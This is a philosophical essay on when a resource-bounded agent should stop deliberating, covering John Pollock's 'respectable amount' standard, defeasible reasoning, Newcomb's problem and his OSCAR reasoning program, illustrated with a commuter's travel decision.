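# When to stop deliberating: non-terminating reasoning and Pollock's "respectable amount" standard

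## Why a decision can always be thought about further

Deliberation is the reasoning by which an agent works out what to do. Theories of rational choice deal mostly with which option the agent should choose, and less with how long it should deliberate first. The question of how long is hard to answer because an agent can keep thinking about almost any decision after one option has come to look best, and further thought can change which option that is. The philosopher John Pollock wanted a theory of rationality for resource-bounded agents, meaning those with limited time, memory and reasoning power. He proposed that such an agent should do a "respectable amount" of reasoning and then choose.

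Suppose that on Monday evening Nora has to decide how to get to a job interview at ten the next morning, in a city ninety kilometres away. She can take the 8.05 train or drive. The timetable on her kitchen wall lists the 8.05 as arriving at 9.20, and she finds trains less tiring than motorways, so she decides on the train. She could stop thinking there, but she could also continue in at least four ways.

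Nora may think of a consideration that defeats her present conclusion. For example, the timetable on the wall is the summer one, and the railway switched to its winter timetable on Sunday. She already knew both facts but had not put them together.

She may think of a new option. She could travel tonight and sleep at her sister's, or drive to a station halfway and catch a train from there. She didn't start with a complete list of options, and she has to compare each new one with the rest.

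She may refine an estimate. If she put the chance of a late train at one in ten, she can ask whether that figure holds for Tuesdays, for the rush hour, or for this line in autumn. Any of the answers might change the estimate enough to alter her ranking of the options.

Finally, she may ask whether to keep thinking. Another half-hour might save her from a mistake, or she might only lose sleep. To work out which, she has to think more, and she can also ask whether that thinking is worth the time.

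Only some of this further thinking requires new information. Nora can notice that her timetable is out of date, or think of her sister's spare room, without learning anything more. So she cannot stop just because she has run out of facts to look up, since she may still have a lot to work out from the facts she has.

### Defeasible reasoning, justification and warrant

Nora's inference from the timetable is defeasible, meaning that she can reasonably accept the conclusion but may have to withdraw it when she learns or infers more. In deductive reasoning, by contrast, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. As a high-school student, Pollock rediscovered Hume's problem of induction, which is that no run of past cases guarantees the next one, and for a while he thought that nobody could know anything. By his account in *Epistemology*, it took him a couple of weeks to calm down and conclude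 that good reasons need not be deductive. He first wrote about defeasible reasoning in an appendix to his 1965 dissertation, when, he says, nearly all philosophers took good reasoning to be deductive.

A defeater is a consideration that removes the support an argument gives its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Defeasible Reasoning* presents two kinds, rebutting and undercutting, as part of Pollock's development of an idea of Roderick Chisholm's. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false, as when a neighbour tells Nora that the 8.05 no longer runs. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the reason and the conclusion without counting against the conclusion itself. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock 1994) gives the example of a thing that looks red, which is a reason to believe that it is red. If I then learn that red lights are shining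 on it, and that such lights can make things look red when they are not, I lose that reason but gain no reason to think the thing is some other colour. Similarly, learning that her timetable is old removes Nora's reason to believe there is an 8.05, though the train may well still run.

What an agent may reasonably believe therefore depends on how far it has reasoned. Pollock calls a belief justified if the agent's reasoning so far supports it, taking into account any defeaters the agent has found. He calls it warranted if it would be supported once all possible relevant reasoning was complete, which he describes as "justification in the limit". Before Nora remembers the timetable change, she is justified in believing that the 8.05 will get her there on time, but the belief is not warranted, assuming nothing else she knows would restore it.

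A claim can also be warranted without anyone being justified in believing it. Fermat's conjecture, a claim about whole numbers that mathematicians failed to prove for centuries, is a necessary truth, meaning that it could not have been false. In *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification*, Pollock denies that this was enough to justify anybody in believing it before Andrew Wiles proved it. Justification depends on the arguments somebody has actually produced, but warrant, as just defined, does not, so the conjecture was presumably warranted long before anyone was justified in believing it.

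A person making a decision only ever has justification. If her reasoning has no last step, she cannot wait for warrant before she acts.

### Expected utility and the cost of thinking

The usual measure of how good an option is, given uncertainty about how things will turn out, is its expected utility: the average value of the option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In symbols, an option P whose outcomes x₁ to xₙ have probabilities p₁ to pₙ and values u(x₁) to u(xₙ) has the expected utility

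V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* illustrates the idea with a bet that has even chances of losing 10 euros and winning 20. If the bettor's only aim is money, the bet is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5 euros. If the chance of losing were two in three, the bet would be worth nothing.

Suppose Nora gives arriving on time the value 100 and arriving late the value 0. If the train has a 90 per cent chance of being on time and driving has an 85 per cent chance, the train's expected value is higher, at 90 to 85. Then she finds that rush-hour trains on the line run late one day in five, which lowers the train to 80 and puts the car ahead. Another twenty minutes reading roadworks notices might lead her to lower the car to 75, and the train would lead again. The expected-value formula ranks the options for any given set of numbers,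 but she needs some other way to decide when to stop revising them.

An agent in doubt about what to believe can often just withhold judgement. If two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining, and there is no other evidence, Pollock thinks one should believe neither of them. Action is different, since doing nothing is itself one of the options and has an expected utility like the others. In one of Pollock's examples, the considerations for two picnic sites balance and either site is better than no picnic, so it is reasonable to pick one at random. In another, the evidence for two diseases balances and the treatment for the wrong one would do grave harm, so a doctor may do better to treat neither for now. In both cases the agent still has to decide what to do without having reached a firm belief.

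Standard expected-utility theory leaves out the cost of thinking, because it applies to an agent who already knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. In a passage from the 1960s quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, illustrated the problem with a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from what she knows about π, so to comply fully with the theory she would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could be changed to account for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe that this would lead to paradox, though he could not prove it.

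One difficulty is a regress. Nora's first problem is whether to take the train or the car. If thinking about it takes time and effort, she has a second problem, whether to think for another ten minutes. Solving that also takes time and effort, which gives her a third. Thorstad (2022) calls this the regress problem and counts it among the paradoxes of bounded rationality: once a theorist builds the limits of the agent's mind into a model of rational decision, higher-order decision problems keep arising with no obvious end. In practice, nobody works through many of them. But if a theory required a rational agent to always settle the higher-order problem first, Nora could never choose between the train and the car.

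Pollock accepted that decision-making has no natural end. An abstract in his list of writings, *Publications* (Pollock 2013), describes it as "a non-terminating process without a precise target".

### Ideal and real rationality

Much work on rationality begins from ideal agents, who have unlimited reasoning power and memory and so lack Nora's difficulties. Ideal rationality is how such an agent should believe and choose. Pollock studied what he called real rationality, which is how an agent should believe and choose given the limits it has. He allowed that philosophers may define "rationality" so that it covers only ideal agents, with the rest of us as approximations, but that never interested him. He thought people come to philosophy wondering what they themselves should believe and do, and these are questions about creatures with limited minds. In *Thinking about Acting*, his 2006 book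 on decisions, he asks what he should do "given that I am who I am, with all my actual cognitive limitations".

Philosophers often claim that an ideal agent should believe all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Those consequences are endless, and a real agent cannot believe them all. Since an agent has no obligation to do what it cannot do, Pollock concludes that believing them all "is not something we should do".

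Even much weaker demands turn out to be impossible. It sounds modest to require that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites Christopher Cherniak's observation that for as few as 140 logically independent beliefs a full check runs to about 1.4 tredecillion items, a number with 43 digits, and would take an extremely fast computer 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia describes the items as pairs of beliefs, which cannot be right, since 140 beliefs make fewer than ten thousand pairs. The figure fits the number of ways of marking each of the 140 true or false, 2 to the power of 140.)

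Pollock's argument rests on the principle that "ought implies can", which is most convincing in ethics. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a ten-ton truck has pinned Abe to the ground. Beth is standing nearby but cannot lift it, so most people would deny that she ought to. She ought instead to phone for help or comfort him, which she can do.

Whether the principle holds for beliefs is open to dispute. In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) defend the view that the attitude a person is justified in taking to a claim depends on her evidence. They consider the objection that no attitude can be justified if it lies beyond normal human limits, and reply that some standards do lie beyond what people can meet. A teacher may set a standard for an "A" that most students cannot reach, and normal people never meet some standards of artistic excellence. Their main case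 is a person whose evidence supports a belief she cannot form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Belinda, who cannot bring herself to assess the evidence that her son is guilty. Her evidence still seems to support the belief that he is.

The encyclopedia reasonably finds the other two examples weaker. Some students get an "A" and some artists reach the heights, so "cannot" here means only that most people cannot. A standard that no possible student could meet would be foolish. Belinda's case is harder to dismiss, but it concerns how well a belief fits the evidence, which one can judge without telling Belinda how to go about her thinking. Pollock wanted guidance on how to go about thinking. One can hold, with Feldman and Conee, that a belief may be the right one for a person who cannot reach it, and also that she has done nothing wrong in failing to reach it.

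Other defenders of idealisation compare it to physics, where introductory models of force leave out friction and air resistance, and students add them later. A theorist might likewise first work out how an unlimited agent should reason, then add human limits. The ideal would still be useful for judging people. A reflective adult who checks many of her beliefs for consistency comes closer to it than a small child does, and it seems fair to call her more rational. One reply in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that physicists consider the model with friction better, whereas many philosophers treat their ideal as final.

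An ideal agent that draws every inference without using time or effort never has to stop thinking, so a description of it contains no stopping point for humans to approximate. Coming closer to this ideal would just mean thinking longer. An idealiser can answer that the model should be corrected by adding a penalty for each step of thought. This is a serious proposal, but it has to overcome Savage's worry and the regress.

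A defence of bounded rationality need not reject ideal epistemology. Thorstad (2023), who defends bounded rationality, says he does not aim to show that ideal epistemology is unnecessary. But those who lower the standard to fit human beings must decide how far to lower it. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, argues that a creature needs only minimal rationality to count as an agent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the consistency condition in his later book is that an agent with inconsistent beliefs would sometimes eliminate some of the inconsistencies. Anthony Appiah worried that such conditions are too weak, and the encyclopedia gives the example of someone who would meet them by clearing up a few contradictions, and only on Tuesdays. Cherniak went on to develop a more demanding account, which ties what an agent should infer to how human memory works.

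Nora is in a similar position. Because she cannot think forever, she has a reason to stop at some point before she has to leave the house, but no reason to stop at nine rather than ten, or to trust whichever option is ahead when she stops. If reasoning does not stop by itself, what makes a stopping point rational?

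## Pollock's proposal: reason a respectable amount, then choose

Pollock proposes that a real agent should do a respectable amount of reasoning about what to do and then choose whatever that reasoning favours. The choice must be justified by the reasoning done so far, but it does not have to be warranted. If Nora has thought about her journey for a respectable time and the train still looks best, she may take the train, even if another hour of thought would have led her to choose the car.

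In *Rational Cognition*, an undated manuscript, Pollock uses the same distinction to criticize most theories of choice. He reads them as describing where an agent should end up if it could do all the relevant thinking. This "ideal target" is useful, but an agent who knows it still does not know how to deliberate. Similarly, he says an agent should adopt a good plan and improve it when a better one comes along.

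### The argument for an intermediate amount

One can reconstruct the case for the standard in five steps, though the wording and the numbering are not Pollock's:

1. A real agent cannot complete all the reasoning that bears on a choice.
2. An agent that waits until it has completed that reasoning never acts.
3. A choice made on no reasoning at all is not rational.
4. Real agents can sometimes choose rationally.
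5. So, for some choices, an amount of reasoning greater than none and less than all is enough.

Pollock argues that complete reasoning is out of reach because there are always infinitely many possible actions, and no agent with limited resources can consider them all. On a common reading of decision theory, a rational agent considers every possible action and picks one with the highest expected utility. Pollock concludes that this rule cannot be part of human rationality as it stands, though he suspects that some heavily qualified version of it is.

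Having infinitely many options is not quite enough to establish this. A shopkeeper who can set any price between one euro and two has infinitely many options, but if she knows how sales vary with price, she can use calculus to find the best one. Nora has no such formula, since her options include trains, cars, her sister's spare room and things she hasn't thought of, and nothing guarantees that the next one she thinks of will resemble the last. The argument works for most decisions, because most are like hers.

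If reasoning never terminates, an agent that waits to complete it will never act. Pollock retells the medieval tale of Buridan's ass, which starved midway between two equally good bales of hay because it could not decide which to eat. He uses the tale, like the two picnic sites, to make a point about ties. But an agent that insisted on complete reasoning would be as badly off as the ass in every decision, even if one bale were plainly bigger. In an example from an essay on bounded rationality published by Edge, deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is of little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

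The claim that choosing without reasoning is irrational is an assumption, and it is too strong as it stands. A driver who brakes when a child runs into the road has not reasoned about it, and nobody would call her irrational. Pollock points out that a person crossing her front lawn to the door does better to follow rules of thumb, such as walking around the tricycle and not over it, than to treat the walk as a problem in quantum mechanics. One could say that the reasoning behind such habits took place earlier, but it seems simpler to restrict the claim to choices that, like Nora's, give the agent both a reason to deliberate and the time to do it.

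A defender of ideal rationality can deny the remaining premise, that real agents can sometimes choose rationally. Feldman and Conee held that people may be unable to meet the right standard for belief. Someone who took the same view of choice would say that every human decision falls short of the standard, though some come closer than others. More reasoning would then often be better, but no amount would be enough. Pollock's account of what rational norms are gives him a reason to reject this view, so his argument for a respectable amount of reasoning depends on that account.

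Even if one grants all the premises, they establish only that some amount of reasoning is sufficient, not what that amount is. Similarly, a cook who knows only that some amount of food between none and an endless supply is enough for dinner cannot work out the portions. Appiah worried that Cherniak's minimal rationality might demand too little, and the same worry applies here.

The argument also doesn't show that enough reasoning stays enough. Suppose Nora thinks for ten minutes, finds nothing wrong with taking the 8.05 train and could reasonably go to bed. In the eleventh minute she remembers that the railway has changed its timetable. She has now reasoned more than when it was fine to stop, but she can't reasonably stop now and rely on the 8.05. She has to check the timetable or choose a plan that doesn't depend on that train. So an agent can have done a respectable amount of reasoning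 at one point and still need to do more later.

### Newcomb's problem

In *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, Pollock (2010) examined a decision in which this happens several times. The problem is named after the physicist William Newcomb and was first published by Nozick (1969). Pollock's paper appeared in an issue of *Synthese* on realistic standards for decisions.

An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor with an excellent record forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows all of this.

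The usual argument for taking only the opaque box starts from the predictor's record. Suppose it is right nine times in ten. Of the people who take one box, nine in ten find the million, so the choice has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Of those who take both, only one in ten finds it, and the expected value is 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. The predictor doesn't even have to be very good. If it is right with probability a, whichever option the agent picks, one box comes out ahead whenever

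a × 1,000,000 > (1 − a) × 1,000,000 + 1,000,

which holds for any a above 0.5005.

The usual argument for taking both boxes does not depend on the predictor's record. The million is already in the opaque box or it isn't. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if it is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't, so the agent is $1,000 better off either way. Philosophers call this dominance reasoning, where one option dominates another if it does better in every possible case.

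Pollock thinks that each argument points to something that seems relevant but that neither is complete. The agent needs a general principle of rational decision to get from the predictor's record, or from the fixed contents of the box, to a choice, and Pollock thinks the attempts to supply one rely on incorrect principles.

Simple counterexamples show how this can go wrong. The argument for one box seems to need the principle that an agent should choose the option that would be the best news about how things will turn out. But people who visit a doctor are more likely to be ill than people who don't, and nobody should avoid the doctor to make illness less likely. The argument for both boxes seems to need the principle that an agent should always take a dominant option. Suppose a cyclist is deciding whether to spend $20 on a lock. Whether or not someone steals the bicycle, she will be $20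 better off if she hasn't bought the lock, so not buying dominates buying. This reasoning is absurd, because the lock makes theft less likely.

Someone who favors taking both boxes will answer that dominance reasoning is sound as long as the choice does not influence the state of the world. This is a sensible qualification, but the agent must then find out whether it is met, and the predictor's record cannot settle that. In Nozick's version, the agent trusts the predictor because, as far as she knows, it has never been wrong about her and has often been right about other people, many of them like her. This record is excellent evidence that the next prediction will be correct, but it does not show how the predictor gets its predictions right.

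Pollock proposes asking how the predictor comes to be accurate. If it studied the agent yesterday, through a brain scan or a long interview, then it relied on facts settled before she chose, and nothing she does now can change what is in the box. If an accomplice secretly fills or empties the box after she announces her choice, then her choice does affect the contents, and she should take one box. If the predictor somehow saw the future, the case would be stranger, because her choice would affect something that happened earlier. The reference article *Newcomb's problem* makes the same general point, that different explanations of the predictor's accuracy lead to different rational choices, and diagrams the explanations much as a 1977 paper by J. L. Mackie does.

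In the usual story, the contents of the boxes are already settled when the agent chooses. Let q be the probability that the million is in the opaque box. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000 × q, and taking both is worth 1,000,000 × q + 1,000. Because the choice has no influence on q, the agent should take both boxes whatever q is. This reasoning follows causal decision theory, which evaluates an option by what it would bring about and ignores what choosing it would merely indicate.

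The theory needs a kind of probability that reflects how actions influence outcomes. Pollock defined one in an earlier paper, *Causal probability*, and described it as related to a definition by Brian Skyrms. Definitions of the Skyrms type take the probability of an outcome given the action and each possible state of the things the agent cannot influence, then average these probabilities, weighting each by how likely that state is. Applied to the boxes, this gives the calculation with q. Unlike Skyrms, Pollock uses objective probabilities, because he thinks degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability make no sense for real agents.

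Asking how the predictor works gives an agent a reason to think that dominance reasoning applies in this case. An agent who trusted dominance reasoning without asking would also take both boxes, but the same reasoning would lead her to leave her bicycle unlocked.

### What the agent would choose at each point

An agent working through the problem might stop at any of several points:

| What the agent has considered so far | What it would take |
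|---|---|
| The predictor is nearly always right | The opaque box |
| The million is already there or it isn't | Both boxes |
| Each argument relies on a principle that fails elsewhere | No supported choice, though it still has to pick |
| The predictor worked from facts settled before the choice | Both boxes |
| The predictor may have worked out what the agent's own way of deciding would produce | The opaque box, on one theory |

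Pollock's argument ends at the fourth row. It is described in the abstract of his paper as "a more complete argument", which allows for further arguments. The fifth row comes from logical decision theory, as described in the Alignment Forum article *Newcomb's Problem*. On this view, an agent should decide as though it were choosing the output of its decision procedure. If the predictor forecast the choice by working out what that procedure would produce, then both the prediction and the act depend on the same output, and an agent does better if that output is "one box". A causal decision theorist will reply that the box is already full or empty, whatever procedure the agent runs.

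Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, also argue for taking one box, based on how a rational person's psychological states cohere over time. They present the problem as a game show in which a predictor called Cassandra is right 99 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, the simple expected-value calculation gives $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

Stopping at the first row seems too early to be respectable for anyone with a few minutes to spare, because the agent has overlooked something in plain view in the description of the problem. Stopping at the second row after accepting the first argument is worse in one way, because the agent has two arguments for opposite conclusions and has accepted the later one merely because it came later. At the third row, the agent knows that its arguments have gaps, and it has an obvious question to ask next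 unless time has run out. The fourth row looks like a respectable place to stop, since the agent has found and used the fact that the disagreement depended on.

This does not mean that the fourth row has the right answer. Philosophers have argued about the problem since 1969, and an agent that had to wait for them to agree would never open a box. A contestant on a stage may have done a respectable amount of reasoning by the fourth row, and so may a professor who, after a year's work, has gone on to the fifth and takes one box. If both have, then a respectable amount of reasoning does not lead everyone to the same choice. Pollock can accept this because his standard requires justification, not warrant.

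We also can't judge who has reasoned enough by how much they win. If the predictor is good, people who stop at the first row mostly leave with $1 million, while people who go on to Pollock's argument mostly leave with $1,000. One-boxers consider this strong support for their view. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor had already rewarded a certain kind of person, and that each winner left another $1,000 behind. Whichever side is right, the people who stopped at the first row didn't win more because they thought more carefully.

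### Quantity, quality or procedure

"A respectable amount" can mean at least three different things, and how precise the standard is depends on which one it means.

Taken literally, a "respectable amount" of reasoning is a quantity, such as a number of minutes or inferences, which an observer with a clock could check. But quantity alone means little. Two minutes spent remembering that the summer timetable is out of date would be worth more to Nora than an hour spent rereading it. The amount would also have to vary with the stakes and the time available, since choosing a house warrants more time than choosing a sandwich. A formula could link minutes to stakes, but the standard would then depend on that formula, and somebody would have to explain why it is the right one.

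A reader might instead take "respectable" to describe how good the reasoning is. On this reading, Nora has done enough if she has compared her main options, looked for the more obvious ways her plan could fail, and dealt with any defeaters she has noticed. This fits the boxes well, because the agent at the first row missed an obvious consideration and the agent at the third left a known gap open. It also explains why Nora could stop in the tenth minute but not in the eleventh. But it leaves open what counts as obvious, and to whom. After the train fails to appear, the change of timetable will look very obvious. If a critic can count any defeater that Nora missed as a flaw in her reasoning, the standard moves back towards warrant, which nobody can reach. The quality reading therefore needs a limit on what a person could fairly be expected to notice, and that limit is about as hard to state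 as the original standard.

The third possibility is that an agent has reasoned respectably if it has followed a good procedure for deliberating that includes a way of stopping. Such an agent may still miss something, but through bad luck rather than carelessness. This reading fits best with the rest of Pollock's philosophy, because he thinks of rationality as a kind of knowing how.

### Rationality as knowing how

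Pollock starts from ordinary skills. Someone who can ride a bicycle knows what to do when it leans, but may be unable to write a treatise on cycling. A tennis player knows at each instant how to move the racket, but cannot describe what she should do, even at that instant. Philosophers call this procedural knowledge, as opposed to knowledge that something is so. Pollock proposes that people have procedural knowledge of how to think, most of it probably innate, and that the norms of rationality describe this knowledge.

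Pollock contrasts this with a naval officer who looks up the regulation whenever he is in doubt. Rules for belief cannot all work like that, because a person applying a written rule must first have a justified belief that it covers her case. To get that belief she would have to apply another rule, and so on without end.

Pollock gives this argument for belief, but it also bears on stopping. If Nora had to consult a rule to find out whether she had thought enough, she would have to think about whether the rule applied, and the regress of higher-order decisions would begin. If she knows how to deliberate in the way she knows how to cycle, she can stop without first deciding to. I think this is the best argument for the procedure reading, because that reading avoids a difficulty that any explicit stopping rule faces.

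It also supports the premise that real agents can sometimes choose rationally. If the norms of rationality describe what people know how to do, then people must be able to comply with them, even though they often fail to. Pollock borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what speakers know about their language, and performance, what they actually say. Speakers often leave sentences unfinished and break the rules of grammar, and they can usually recognise the mistake when they think about it. Similarly, a person who chose a house in ten seconds may know that she should have thought longer.

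### Does the phrase only name the problem?

An obvious complaint is that the standard is empty, and that Pollock has named the problem without solving it. If Nora asks how long she should think, the answer is "a respectable amount". If she asks how much that is, the answer is as much as a rational agent would think before choosing, which is what she wanted to know.

A defender can reply that a theory of rationality may describe a competence without supplying a formula. English speakers could tell which sentences were grammatical long before any linguist wrote down a rule. Vague standards can also be usable. We can be sure that ten seconds is too little thought for buying a house and that a month is too much for ordering lunch, even if we don't know exactly where the boundaries lie. Pollock's standard at least rules out requiring an agent to wait for warrant, and it rules out taking the first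 option that comes to mind when the agent has reason and time to deliberate.

I find the reply half convincing. After observing that speakers have a competence, linguists try to state its rules and test them against speakers' judgements. Pollock says that philosophers should likewise treat rational norms as theories to be tested against cases. By that comparison, "respectable amount" marks out something that still has to be explained, as the word "grammatical" did before anyone had written a grammar.

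The comparison also depends on people having reasonably steady judgements about when someone has thought enough. They seem to have such judgements about extreme cases. It is much less clear that they have any for a theory to describe in intermediate cases, such as when Nora is wondering whether to stop at nine or at ten.

A further difficulty is knowing when to stop. Pollock says a golfer can often tell that a stroke is going wrong because it "feels wrong", and that this kind of monitoring lets people correct themselves as they go. Deliberation may have a similar feeling, a nagging sense of having missed something, but one of Pollock's own examples suggests that it can fail when it matters. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, as Pollock describes it, people see four cards showing red, black, a spade and a diamond, and have to say which they must turn over to test whether all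 the red cards are diamonds. Most choose the red card and the diamond. They should choose the red card and the spade, because the claim is false if the spade is red, whereas the diamond can't refute it whatever its colour.

Pollock takes the mistake to be one of performance, because people see the right answer once someone explains it. He may be right, but the participants presumably felt they had thought enough when they answered, and they saw the right answer only after another person supplied the missing step. Competence that shows only after such help is of limited use to someone deciding alone when to stop.

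Pollock's view also makes the standard relative to the kind of agent. He separates human rationality from a broader, generic kind that differently built agents could share. People have to learn to infer "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q", but an agent with that rule built in would not be irrational. By the same reasoning, an agent that thought faster or remembered more than we do might have to do far more reasoning to reach a respectable amount. Any precise version of the standard would therefore have to specify the abilities of the agent it applies to, rather than set one amount for all agents.

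In *Rational Cognition*, Pollock complains that philosophers have little incentive to get the details right, and that when their theories fail, it is usually because the details cannot be made to work. His remedy was to turn a theory into a working computer program, which tends to expose the parts its inventor left out. A programmer could not implement "reason a respectable amount" as it stands. She would have to decide what the program should do when it needs to act but still has inferences left to draw.

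## OSCAR: a program whose reasoning never finishes

Pollock faced that decision when he wrote OSCAR, a program he worked on from the 1980s. OSCAR is a design for an artificial agent that forms beliefs, makes plans and carries them out. Its reasoning never finishes. When it has to act, it acts on whatever its reasoning supports at that moment, and then it goes on reasoning.

### How the program reasons

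OSCAR stores its reasoning in a network that Pollock calls an inference graph. The nodes are the agent's starting information and the conclusions it has drawn. One kind of link joins a conclusion to the reasons for it, and another joins a defeater to the inference it attacks. OSCAR adds inferences to the graph one at a time. As Pollock describes it, a new conclusion may defeat an inference already in the graph, and an old conclusion may defeat the new inference, so the program has to record both kinds of defeat. It then recomputes which conclusions are undefeated.

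For simple cases, Pollock's undated overview, *OSCAR*, gives four rules:

1. A conclusion is undefeated if it is part of the starting information or if at least one undefeated argument supports it.
2. An argument is undefeated if all its inferences are.
3. An argument is defeated if an undefeated argument supports a defeater for one of its inferences.
4. If no undefeated argument does so, the argument is undefeated.

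Finding an argument and accepting its conclusion are therefore separate steps. A purely deductive program can accept a conclusion as soon as it has proved it, but OSCAR has to check the conclusion against the rest of the graph and repeat the check whenever the graph changes. OSCAR also keeps its defeated arguments. According to Pollock's patent, *Architecture for an artificial agent that reasons defeasibly*, the program should mark a conclusion as defeated but continue to draw inferences from it. If a later discovery restores the conclusion, those inferences will be ready for use.

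A program that drew every inference it could would soon accumulate a great many useless conclusions. From P and Q it could infer "P and Q", then join that to a third belief, and so on without end. OSCAR splits "P and Q" into its parts automatically, but it joins two beliefs only if it has an interest in the combined claim. Its interests start with questions that come up in planning. To work out whether Nora can have breakfast and still be at her interview by ten, OSCAR breaks the question into two smaller ones and looks for what would answer each. Meanwhile it reasons forwards from what it already believes, until the two lines of reasoning meet. New conclusions and new interests wait in a queue, and OSCAR uses a priority scheme to choose which to take up next.

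This arrangement seems to be efficient. Geoff Sutcliffe, a founder of a library of test problems for theorem-proving programs, chose 212 problems for a contest between OSCAR and Otter, a successful prover of the time. Pollock reports that OSCAR was 40 times faster on average and solved 16 problems that Otter didn't, while Otter solved 3 that OSCAR didn't. These were deductive problems, though, so finding a proof was enough to settle them. The contest is evidence that OSCAR finds answers quickly, but it doesn't show how long to look for objections to an answer.

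The patent includes something close to a stopping rule for single questions. Each question has a degree of interest, and an answer is adequate only if its support is at least that strong, so more important questions need better-supported answers. Pollock measures support on a scale from 0 to 1. As Hitchcock (1999) explains in *John L. Pollock's theory of rationality*, if a generalisation holds with probability r, where r is above one half, applying it to a single case gives a reason of strength 2 × (r − 0.5). If timetables are right 95 per cent of the time, Nora's timetable gives her a reason of strength 0.9. A chain of inferences has the same strength as its weakest inference.

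This rule is precise, but it measures only the arguments the program has already found. Nora's conclusion about the 8.05 has a strength of 0.9 until the program works out that the timetable is old, and then its strength drops to zero.

### One recommendation in four stages

Suppose Nora gives her problem to a program that works like OSCAR. (The example is invented, and much simpler than a real run.) She enters four facts at the start:

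- The timetable on the wall lists an 8.05 that arrives at 9.20.
- It is the summer timetable, and the winter one began on Sunday.
- A railway leaflet in her drawer says that the winter timetable changes only weekend trains.
- The date on the leaflet is last year's.

The program recommends the train if it has an undefeated argument that the 8.05 will get her there on time, and otherwise it recommends the car. It finds the relevant arguments one by one.

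| Stage | Argument just found | "The 8.05 will get her there on time" | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The wall timetable lists the train | Undefeated | Take the train (accepted) |
| 2 | The timetable is out of date, so it is no guide to tomorrow's trains | Defeated | Drive (train withdrawn) |
| 3 | Only weekend trains have changed, so the old timetable will do for a Tuesday | Undefeated | Take the train (restored) |
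| 4 | The leaflet is a year old, so it is no guide to this winter's changes | Defeated | Drive (train withdrawn again) |

One can work out the statuses at each stage by starting with the newest argument and working backward. At stage three, nothing attacks the argument from the leaflet, so the fourth rule makes it undefeated. It then defeats the argument that the timetable is out of date, by the third rule. This leaves the original argument for the train with no undefeated defeater, so the fourth rule makes it undefeated again. At stage four, the date on the leaflet reverses all three statuses.

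In a single chain of this kind, the original argument is undefeated if an even number of arguments follow it and defeated if an odd number do. After stage four, the right recommendation depends on whether there is a fifth argument, which the program cannot infer from the length of the chain so far.

Nora had entered all four facts at the start, so only further inference changed the recommendation. Pollock calls reasoning "doubly defeasible" if both new information and further inference can overturn its conclusions. He thought most work on defeasible reasoning had dealt only with new information. As far as he knew, OSCAR was the only working program that allowed for both.

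The four rules are not enough when arguments attack each other in a circle. The two friends who disagree about the rain give reports that defeat each other, and there is no newest argument to start from. Pollock's solution from the mid-1990s was to consider every consistent way of marking arguments as defeated or undefeated that leaves as few as possible unmarked. An argument counts as undefeated only if it is undefeated in all of these markings. One marking favours the first friend and another favours the second, so OSCAR believes neither.

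Pollock revised this part of the theory several times. Prakken and Horty's *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument* describes a case that led to one revision. Albert and Bob each say that the other is an unreliable witness. Albert also says that a suspect hit the victim, and Donald says that the suspect didn't. By the rule from the 1990s, one should believe neither Albert nor Donald about the suspect. But if Albert accuses Bob of being unreliable, Bob accuses Carole, and Carole accuses Albert, then by the same rule one should believe Donald. Pollock came to think that it should make no difference whether the circle of accusers has two members or three, and in 2009 he proposed new rules.

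So two agents could stop at the same point, with the same arguments, and still get different recommendations from different versions of the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn objected that Pollock had no standard for choosing between rules except his intuitions about how a reasonable person would respond to each case. The witness example partly supports this objection, since an intuition about the circle of three overturned the older rule. Pollock would hardly have denied this, because he thought theories of rationality should be tested against such cases.

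### Why there is no last step

OSCAR can't hold back each conclusion until it is safe from defeat. The reason is easier to see if we start with deduction.

A set is recursively enumerable if a program could list its members so that every member eventually appears and nothing else does. The program may run forever, but it never has to remove anything from the list. The conclusions that follow deductively from a set of premises in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not") form such a set, because a program can generate the possible proofs one by one, shortest first, and list what each proves.

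A program that can list the consequences of its premises may still be unable to tell whether a given claim is one of them. It will eventually find a proof if the claim follows from the premises, but it may search forever if the claim doesn't. The logician Alonzo Church proved that no procedure can settle every such question.

A defeasible conclusion requires a supporting argument and the absence of any undefeated defeater. An agent can establish that a defeater exists by finding one, but to establish that none exists, it would have to know that a search that has found nothing so far never will.

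The warranted conclusions are not recursively enumerable, meaning that no program can list them all without ever having to cross one out. Pollock credits this result to work by Raymond Reiter and David Israel in 1980. To prove it, take any claim F in first-order logic, and imagine an agent with a defeasible reason to believe something else, P. Suppose that only a proof of F would defeat that reason. Then P is warranted exactly when F has no proof. If a program could list the warranted conclusions, we could run it alongside a second program that searches for a proof of F. If F has a proof, the second program will find it. If F has no proof, P will appear on the first program's list. Either way, we would eventually learn whether F has a proof. Since F could be any claim, we would have the general procedure that Church showed to be impossible.

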